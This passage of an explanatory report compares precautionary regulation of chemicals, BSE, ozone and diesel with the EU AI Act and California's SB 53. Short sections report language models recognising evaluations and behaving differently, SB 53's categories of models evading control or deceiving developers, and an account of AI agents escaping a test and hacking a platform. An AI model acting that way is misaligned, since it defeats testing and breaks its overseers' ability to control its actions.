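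While the EU was defending this ban, it allowed farmers to give piglets carbadox and olaquindox, two antibacterial drugs that also promote growth. It did so despite evidence that carbadox causes cancer. The Appellate Body called this difference in treatment unjustifiable, though it didn't regard the hormone ban as disguised protectionism. The EU stopped allowing both drugs soon afterwards.

Neither the hormone rules nor any others in force at the time prevented bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British vets identified this fatal brain disease in 1986. It spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In 1989 a British government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to people remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong, which is a fair description of a tail risk.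 The official inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that many people had taken the Southwood report as scientific assurance that beef was safe and had overlooked the warning.

In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of the human brain disease Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). A surveillance unit in Edinburgh had noticed ten unusual cases, mostly in young people. The EU banned exports of British beef only after this announcement, whereas the United States had banned British cattle in 1989. An earlier European ban would have hurt one of the EU's own members, while the American ban cost Americans little because they bought few British cattle. The hormone ban likewise put much of its cost on foreign producers.

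US regulators also acted early on blood. They began turning away donors who had lived in Britain when no study had yet shown that transfusions could pass on the human disease. The later version of the rule excluded anyone who had spent at least three months there between 1980 and 1996, and the regulators called the rule a "precautionary measure", according to Fabry and Garbasso. In 2004, British doctors reported the first probable case of transmission by transfusion.

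About 178 people in Britain have died of the new disease, close to the number of cancers implied by Lucier's estimate, but the uncertainty was very different. In 2000 Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain* that the eventual death toll could be anywhere from 63 to 136,000. Nobody could exclude a disaster in advance, so the modest number of deaths does not show that early action was unnecessary.

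### The ozone layer and greenhouse gases

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Four years later, with the science still in dispute, the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, a use that accounted for about half of the country's CFC consumption. Sweden and Norway did the same, while Britain, France and Italy did little. From 1974 to 1985 American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45% and European consumption rose by 10%, according to Fabry and Garbasso.

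The American ban covered only one use of CFCs and left out refrigerators, air conditioning and foams. The scientific models of the time also left out reactions on the surfaces of clouds high above the poles, and they predicted a slow, modest thinning of the ozone layer. In 1985 three British scientists, using ground instruments in Antarctica, reported that springtime ozone there had dropped by about a third. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and by 1997 the United States and the EU had practically stopped using CFCs. Manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to phase those down too.

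Europe then took the lead on climate change. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the EU agreed to cut its emissions for 2008–2012 to 8% below 1990 levels, and it met that target. The United States signed the treaty with a target of 7% but never ratified it. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, and it then set emission standards for cars and trucks.

EPA reversed that policy on 12 February 2026, when it rescinded the 2009 finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles, according to its *Final Rule* (2026). EPA argues that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate these emissions from new vehicles at all, and estimates the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. If that reading prevails, the act will not cover vehicles' greenhouse gases, and even a future EPA that wanted to regulate them could not. Massachusetts, California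 and other challengers have asked a court to overturn the decision, while carmakers have urged the court not to bring the old standards back, according to Guillén's *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (2026).

EPA has also repealed part of its 2024 carbon rules for power plants. Health groups, states and cities are challenging the repeal, and both disputes were still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, estimates that the power plant repeal could add about 7.5 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide and cause as many as 84,000 premature deaths by 2047.

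### Europe's turn to diesel

A diesel car typically emits 10–20% less carbon dioxide per kilometer than a similar petrol car because its engine uses fuel more efficiently. It also emits more nitrogen oxides, gases that form ozone and fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease. From the late 1990s, European carmakers relied on diesel to meet carbon dioxide targets negotiated with the European Commission. Most governments already taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, and several began to base car taxes on carbon dioxide emissions. Diesel's share of new cars in the EU rose from 28% in 2000 to more than 52% in 2010, while in the United States it was about 1%, according to Fabry and Garbasso.

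European regulators knew that nitrogen oxides were harmful and limited them, but from 2000 the EU allowed diesel cars to emit 0.50 grams per kilometer, against 0.15 for petrol cars. American standards later held both to the same limit. European diesels also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The Volkswagen scandal began in the United States, after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned road tests from West Virginia University. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software that recognized laboratory tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

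Jonson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of excess NOx emissions from diesel cars*, modeled how nitrogen oxides from diesel cars and vans turn into fine particles, and combined the result with epidemiological data on how particles affect death rates. They attributed about 10,000 premature deaths a year in Europe to these emissions, and about half of those to emissions above the legal limits. Anenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel-related NOx emissions*, also included trucks and buses, and attributed about 38,000 deaths worldwide in 2015 to emissions above the limits, about 11,400 of them in the EU. Both figures are model estimates, and nobody can identify the individuals who died.

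Petrol cars would have caused some of the 10,000 deaths too, so the choice of diesel accounts for fewer than that. But the half that came from emissions within the limits resulted from the rules themselves, and stricter enforcement would not have prevented them. The gain for the climate may also have been small. Cames and Helmers (2013), in *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom*, argued that the warming from soot and the energy needed to refine diesel cancelled much or all of the carbon dioxide savings.

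### Risk-risk trade-offs and Sunstein's objection

Diesel is an example of a risk-risk trade-off, in which a measure against one risk increases another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the idea in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They call the risk that a policy is meant to reduce the target risk and the one it increases the countervailing risk, and sort trade-offs by whether the harm and the victims change:

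| | Same people at risk | Different people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a substitute for asbestos also gives brake mechanics cancer | Risk transfer: a taller chimney sends a factory's smoke to another town |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: turning away blood donors protects patients from CJD but leaves them short of blood | Risk transformation: diesel cars reduce warming worldwide but worsen the air in European cities |

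The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned such cases into a general objection to precaution, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein largely accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating, because either can create a danger. Blocking nuclear power, for example, may mean burning more coal.

Yet Sunstein argues that people can apply the strong principle only because they pay attention to some risks and ignore others. They do this partly because of the availability heuristic. They also prefer natural risks to artificial ones, care more about losing what they have than about missing a gain, and overlook indirect effects. On this view, European officials thought diesel was the cautious choice because they were focusing on carbon dioxide.

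The legal scholar Noah Sachs replied in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that the strong principle applies to private activities that create a risk, and that it only sets a default that the proponent can overturn with evidence of safety. Governments have long licensed medicines on this basis without becoming paralyzed. A regulator that knows of a countervailing risk can also take it into account.

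Other defenders limit the principle to cases where its advice is clear. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and find that the other options could lead to outcomes they could not accept. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which nobody may use the principle to recommend a precaution that the same standard of evidence would rule out. Promoting diesel would have failed this test, since the evidence against nitrogen oxides was at least as good as the evidence on warming.

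These replies answer the charge that precaution is incoherent. They are less effective against Sunstein's point about attention, because a regulator cannot apply a consistency test to a side effect that nobody has thought of. Cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein favors as a corrective, has the same weakness. The first asbestos ban failed partly because EPA had not quantified most of the lives that the ban might save. Sunstein also makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He accepts that a government may reasonably concentrate on avoiding them, as long as it considers the costs and dangers of doing so.

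For the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which precaution was supposedly a response to a false alarm, and judged that only four of the alarms were false. This suggests that critics exaggerate over-regulation, but it cannot establish how often precaution is mistaken. Mistaken bans are harder to discover than mistaken approvals, because a product that stays on the market produces evidence about its safety, while a banned one produces hardly any.

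### Patterns across the three fields

The unnoticed harms were mostly closely related to the ones regulators were watching. Regulators assessed chemicals one at a time and missed the harms from mixtures and substitutes. The EU banned hormones for cattle but allowed a suspected carcinogen for piglets, and it set carbon dioxide targets without accounting for nitrogen oxides. Stricter rules of the same kind would have helped little, and tougher carbon dioxide targets might have put even more diesel vehicles on the road.

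Regulators seldom found these gaps through routine checks. The discoveries came from a farmer's lawyer, university chemists sampling a river, doctors watching for unusual brain disease, scientists in Antarctica and engineers who tested cars on the road. Most of them measured real-world conditions, whereas the companies' safety files and laboratory tests described a product in isolation. They often had no power to act on the harm they found, and the recent asbestos ruling shows how hard it can be for them even to get into court.

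The rules also favored products already in use. TSCA and the EU's older law exempted existing chemicals from testing, and PFOA had been in use for about 60 years before epidemiologists confirmed its effects. REACH removed that exemption, which may be its most important improvement.

These patterns come from a small number of famous cases. Historians rarely write about side effects that regulators foresaw and avoided, so the cases are better evidence of how precaution fails than of how often it fails.

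### Why AI may be different

PFAS stay in the blood for years, so epidemiologists could measure exposure long after it began. A hiring program that wrongly rejects an applicant leaves no such trace unless somebody has kept records. Disputes over chemicals, food and climate were also about physical harm, apart from recent climate lawsuits based on human rights, so they offer little guidance on discrimination or unfair procedure.

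The time available to correct a mistake may be shorter too. Governments learned late that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, but they could still stop their production, and the layer has begun to recover. If people lost control of an advanced AI system, they might not be able to correct the mistake. The cattle disease is a closer parallel than the ozone layer, because officials had to act before they knew how bad the worst case was.

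Testing is less reliable for AI than for a chemical. A solvent behaves the same way in a test as in use, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognize a test, but *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that some language models could often tell test conversations from real ones, though no one had set out to teach them to. EPA could also list 53 uses of methylene chloride and judge each one, but no one can list every use of a general-purpose model.

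AI can in one respect be easier to correct than chemical pollution, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours. Nobody can recall the PFAS already in rivers. That advantage disappears once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can copy them and keep running the model.

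## How does a rights-based law decide which AI harms count?

Nobody can list every use of a language model, so the EU AI Act lists the uses considered most likely to threaten people's health, safety or rights. It bans some of these uses and attaches duties to others. Apart from the separate rules for general-purpose models, a harm mostly counts under the Act because it comes from a listed use.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses the software from the earlier recruitment firm example to rank job applications. The software marks down people with long gaps in their employment. One applicant spent five years caring for her children, so she gets a low rank and the supermarket rejects her. In the Act's terms, the recruitment firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. Most of their duties start only in December 2027.

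### Banned uses and high-risk uses

Both companies must make sure the software does nothing the Act bans outright. Article 5 prohibits inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits using biometric data to guess someone's race, religion or sexual orientation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices extend the emotion rule to job candidates, so the recruitment firm could not add a video tool that scores how enthusiastic they look. Article 5 does not ban ranking written applications.

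Legislators can add to the bans when a new abuse spreads. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and those that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Act's list now has ten entries, although the Commission's public guide lists nine.

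The ranking software appears on the high-risk list in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The provider classifies its own product. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the intended purpose determines the classification, so the firm cannot avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a manager. Nor can it avoid them by splitting the software into harmless-looking modules, because the modules count as one system. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) tells employers to ask whether a tool materially influences the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification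 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, which a provider can show by meeting one of four conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or only prepares for an assessment. A program that finds duplicate applications would probably qualify. The ranking software would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, as the European Commission's *Article 6* page shows. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, such as performance at work.

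A provider who claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The entry originally had to include a short summary of those reasons, but the Digital Omnibus removed that requirement. Outsiders will see which condition a provider relies on, but not its reasons for doing so. A national authority can still ask for the full assessment.

Older software may fall outside the high-risk rules. If the recruitment firm puts its product on the market before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the rules will not apply and the firm can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the supermarket's software has no such deadline. This gap may shrink quickly, because companies often redesign their software.

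### Checks before use

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A penalty for career breaks is a foreseeable risk to women, who take more breaks than men to care for children, so the recruitment firm should test for this effect. But the firm assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to see the results before the software goes on sale.

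Testing for bias can raise a privacy problem. To check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the firm needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as specially protected data. The Digital Omnibus lets providers use such data if no other data, including artificial data, would work, and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias. It extends the permission to deployers such as the supermarket, but states that they have no duty to carry out these checks.

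Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it could harm, who will supervise it and how people can complain. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of software for credit scoring or life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services.

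Selling groceries is not among them. If the applicant had sought a job at a public hospital that used the same software, the AI Act would have required the hospital to consider the risk to her rights. The supermarket has no such duty under the Act, although privacy law will usually require it to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which covers some of the same risks.

Both companies have duties for human oversight. The provider must design the software so that a person can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much and override it. The deployer must assign trained staff who have the authority to override it. The deployer must also tell applicants that it uses the system, according to Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. But the Act does not expressly require anyone to reread each rejected application.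 If 3,000 people apply and a manager looks only at the top 50, this applicant's form may go unread by anyone at the supermarket.

### What the rejected applicant can demand

The AI Act gives the applicant only two rights of her own. She can complain to the national authority that monitors AI products and ask the supermarket to explain the decision. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls these rights rudimentary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives the applicant more rights, though some apply to a narrower set of decisions.

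| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions she can ask about | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made them | Significant decisions made solely by automated means |
| Explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Review by a person | No right | Yes, for most automated decisions |
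| Chance to contest the decision | No right | Yes, for most automated decisions |
| Complaint | To a market surveillance authority, with no guaranteed ruling | To a data protection authority, which she can take to court if it does not act |
| Compensation | None | Yes, if a breach of the GDPR harmed her |

The supermarket can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated because a manager made it. The Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could cover a ranking that managers almost always follow, but the applicant would have to find out how the managers use it.

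A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), clarified what an explanation must contain. A telephone company had refused a woman a contract that cost about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that a company might show how different data would have changed the result. The rejected applicant could then learn, for example, that she would have ranked much higher without the five-year gap.

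That would explain her own score, but not how the software treats women in general. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, but she may struggle to get those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a complete refusal to give information could count against the employer. The AI Act helps indirectly by letting national equality bodies request the software's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the provider or the supermarket.

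### Proportionality

Even a full explanation leaves open whether the penalty for career breaks is lawful. European courts usually answer such questions with a proportionality test. Under the EU Charter, a limit on a fundamental right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. The measure must then pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, be no more intrusive than any equally effective alternative, and impose a burden that is not excessive for the benefit. A measure that fails any of these requirements is unlawful.

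EU law on indirect sex discrimination applies much the same reasoning to private employers. The supermarket might say it wants reliable staff, which is a legitimate aim. It would then have to show that career breaks predict poor work at a checkout. If a short trial shift would identify good workers equally well, the penalty is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

A careful analyst who multiplied probability by severity would also look for alternatives, but could reach a different answer. Suppose the penalty denies 30 women a fair chance of a job, and the analyst values each lost chance at €2,000. The expected harm is €60,000. If trial shifts would cost an extra €70,000, the supermarket should keep the penalty by this calculation. But in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify sex discrimination solely by the cost of avoiding it, so the supermarket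 would need a reason beyond cost.

Proportionality also protects companies, because the Charter includes a freedom to conduct a business. When the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that create intimate images, they had to justify limiting this freedom and freedom of expression. They argued that the ban was narrow because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Companies whose systems are not intended for such images need only take reasonable and adequate precautions.

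The test is less predictable than a formula because two judges may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a burden is excessive. Under the AI Act, companies often have to make this judgment before any judge does, and Ferrigno and colleagues warn that many, especially smaller ones, may be unprepared.

### Calculating a risk to rights

The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which seems to call for a calculation anyway. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, August 2026) tries to reconcile this definition with proportionality by reading the Act as weighing interests in two steps. Lawmakers first weigh a system's potential harm to rights against its purpose, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. They then weigh the benefit of reducing that risk against the burden on companies and regulators.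 Depending on the result, they ban the system, regulate it or leave it alone.

Each part of the definition allows more than one reading. The probability of harm depends on what counts as an event. Suppose the ranking software has a 0.01% chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant and handles 50,000 applications a year. The chance of at least one wrongful rejection during the year is then about 99%. A provider could truthfully report either figure. A provider that collects no data could estimate the probability as zero, because it has never observed any harm.

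The severity of a harm to someone's rights has no natural unit. EU judges once awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data abroad, but few people would try to put a price on free expression or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms from less to more serious instead, which is roughly what judges do when they decide that one right outweighs another.

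A system's expected risk is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up across all harms. Gasiola and colleagues argue that a law based purely on this formula would contradict the Act's categories. Suppose one system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm rated at 1,000 points, and another has a one-in-two chance of causing a harm rated at 10. Their expected risks are 1 and 5, so a regulator using the formula would focus on the second. A regulator using what the researchers call a severity-first approach would look only at harms above, say, 100 points, and then consider their probability. The researchers think the Act implies this approach. Their main example is the ban on police using live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions but does not depend on how likely harm is.

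That example is weaker evidence for their argument than the rule on emotion recognition. A camera that scans every face in a square interferes with the privacy of everyone who crosses it, so the probability of harm is close to one, and multiplying it by severity could also justify a ban. The emotion recognition rule bans analysing a worker's face to measure enthusiasm but allows the same analysis for medical or safety reasons. Probability and severity might be identical in both cases, so a formula containing only those two terms cannot explain the difference. This shows that purpose matters in the Act, but it is weaker evidence that severity always comes first.

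Their practical worry is "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever method of assessing risk makes its product look safe. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance so far prescribes a method. Because systems that profile people cannot be exempted, the recruitment firm cannot use a risk calculation to get its product off the high-risk list. But the firm still decides how to measure the remaining risk under Article 9, and whether that risk is acceptable.

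### Is the AI Act rights-based?

Because companies make so many of these judgments, some advocates doubt that the Act protects rights well. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi, who both worked on AI policy at the digital rights group Access Now, argue that the Act departs from the GDPR's rights-based approach and so protects human rights less effectively. The hiring example largely supports them, since the applicant's rights to human review, to contest the decision and to compensation all come from the GDPR. However, the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so she keeps those rights. The Act also lets her ask about decisions that a person made with the software's help, which the GDPR may not cover.

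In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), as Ebers reports, the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that when lawmakers turn from rights to risk, they rely on totals and averages, so even immense harm to one person can be hidden by an acceptable overall result. She adds that risk regulation works badly for harms nobody can quantify, and that numbers can hide political choices. Article 9 fits this description closely. The recruitment firm may reasonably judge its remaining error rate acceptable even though this applicant is one of the errors, and the Act offers her no compensation. Kaminski's argument applies much less to the bans, since a company can't defend a banned practice by showing that most people came to no harm.

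Ebers criticizes the Act from the opposite direction, in research supported by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. He favors risk-based regulation but thinks the Act is a poor example of it. He argues that lawmakers fixed the high-risk categories in advance, with little evidence about actual harm, and did not require risks to be compared with benefits. When it proposed the law, the Commission conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. His point about categories holds for hiring, where software that ranks applicants counts as high-risk even if it treats them more fairly than managers do. His point about benefits is less convincing, because the Act's exceptions for medical and safety purposes reflect such a comparison.

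Ebers also objects to managing fundamental rights through risk at all, because risk comes in degrees and a rights violation does not. Proportionality weakens this objection, because judges assess how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is lawful. A yes-or-no verdict can therefore rest on a judgment of degree. The objection is stronger against companies' own risk assessments, which may never lead to a verdict.

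Mei and Sag argue that the EU's AI rules grew out of a long effort to keep a politically divided continent stable, and that talk of rights gives those rules unearned legitimacy. The Act's legal basis offers some support, since the EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market and has no general power to harmonize human rights law. But stability does not easily explain the new ban on intimate images. Whether a realistic picture is illegal depends on whether the person in it consented, which is how a law would treat an individual right. Even if Mei and Sag are correct about the EU's motives, courts can still enforce a right that lawmakers granted for the sake of stability.

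Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes the law as a compromise between protecting rights and encouraging innovation. He compares it with the early Industrial Revolution, when legal systems tolerated exploding boilers in the hope of later benefits. Calling the Act a compromise fits its text better than either label. Lawmakers chose many of the Act's listed uses because those uses threaten rights, but they gave most of the work to companies and most of the powers to public authorities. Mantelero thinks the fundamental rights impact assessment is crucial if the Act is to be more than a product safety law, but most private employers do not have to carry one out when they use AI to hire.

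## How does a catastrophe-based law decide which AI harms count?

For models above its computing threshold, whether California's SB 53 covers a harm depends on how many people a single incident could hurt and what the model would have to do to hurt them. Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 has no list of uses.

### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts an existing model) toward its threshold of 10^26 training operations. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk from a model above the threshold is catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count toward the billion. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

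- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act excludes information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

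Suppose an attacker follows a frontier model's advice and releases a nerve agent in a railway station, seriously injuring 60 people. The risk of such an attack counts under the act. It wouldn't count if the attack injured only 40 people, or if twelve unconnected attackers injured five people each, for the same total of 60, because no single incident would be large enough. The act doesn't define "single incident", so a court might have to decide whether a coordinated series of attacks is one incident or several.

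The kind of attack matters as much as the toll. If the attacker had used a truck bomb, the model's advice would not count even if hundreds of people died, because conventional explosives are not on the list and a person carried out the attack. If a hacker directed a model step by step and caused $2 billion in damage, that would probably not count either, because a person was supervising the model. Loss of control is on the list, but only where it could foreseeably lead to harm above the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

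### Duties, incident reports and penalties

SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little is not large, however capable its model is. It must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

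A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. SB 53 doesn't specify what level of danger is unacceptable or what the outside assessors must check. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

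An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to the news site Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

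- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A single injury can make either of the first two reportable, so the threshold for reporting is sometimes far lower than 50 casualties. But only deception is reportable before anyone is hurt or any property is damaged, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

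Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that this gets the order wrong. Incident reports are supposed to prompt an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, until somebody investigates. They wrote after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in summer 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A California official said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and then asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). California's Attorney General has since sued the company over the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

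SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to report them. The public may also find it hard to tell whether companies comply, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, Mission Local reported.

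### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules on systemic risk

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

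The amended text published by the New York State Senate copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. But New York is stricter in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, starting when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay a share of its costs. The office can make rules and ask for more information, but it does not approve models. Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

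The EU AI Act defines its equivalent, systemic risk, much more broadly. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and companies that rely on the model.

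| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25, but the Commission can add or exempt models |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | No figure, but a significant impact that can spread at scale |
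| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

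The broad definition lets the EU count harms that SB 53 excludes. A model that spread the same bias through thousands of hiring tools could in principle pose a systemic risk, even though nobody would die. But the definition also creates uncertainty for developers, who have to judge what "significant" means, while in California they can start from a numerical threshold.

The EU's rules also have more force. They require developers to reduce systemic risks, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to follow their own plans. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

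### Why single out rare events?

Suppose an accident has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million people:

expected deaths per year = 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000

A product that is certain to kill 1,000 people every year kills 100,000 over a century. An accident with about a 1% chance of killing at least 10 million people in that time, and about a 99% chance of killing nobody, has the same expected toll. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would give the two the same priority. SB 53 could cover the accident, but it would not cover the product at all if the product killed its victims one at a time.

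One argument for treating the product and the accident differently is that existing law handles the product better, because regulators can tighten the rules after the first deaths and victims' families can sue. With the accident, there are no earlier deaths to warn regulators.

Lawsuits are also poor at deterring very large accidents. If a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, 10 million deaths would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. No company could pay more than a small fraction of that, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent such an accident. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

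These arguments are strongest for disasters far larger than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, which many plane crashes exceed. A large AI company could pay compensation for 51 deaths. The low threshold makes more sense as a way to learn about dangerous models before they cause a larger disaster.

### Fat tails and Weitzman's argument

An average is a good guide when extreme cases are too rare to affect it much. Adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand people barely changes their average height, but adding a billionaire raises their average wealth by about a million dollars. Wealth has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to have a large effect on the average. Deaths in wars and pandemics seem to follow a similar pattern.

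Suppose a type of accident kills more than 1,000 people in one year out of 100, and each tenfold rise in the death toll makes it ten times rarer. Accidents that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people then add about 23 deaths to the average annual death toll, as do those that kill 10,000 to 100,000 and each tenfold band above that. If each tenfold rise makes the accident only five times rarer, every band adds twice as much as the band below it, and most of the average comes from the largest disasters anyone considers possible.

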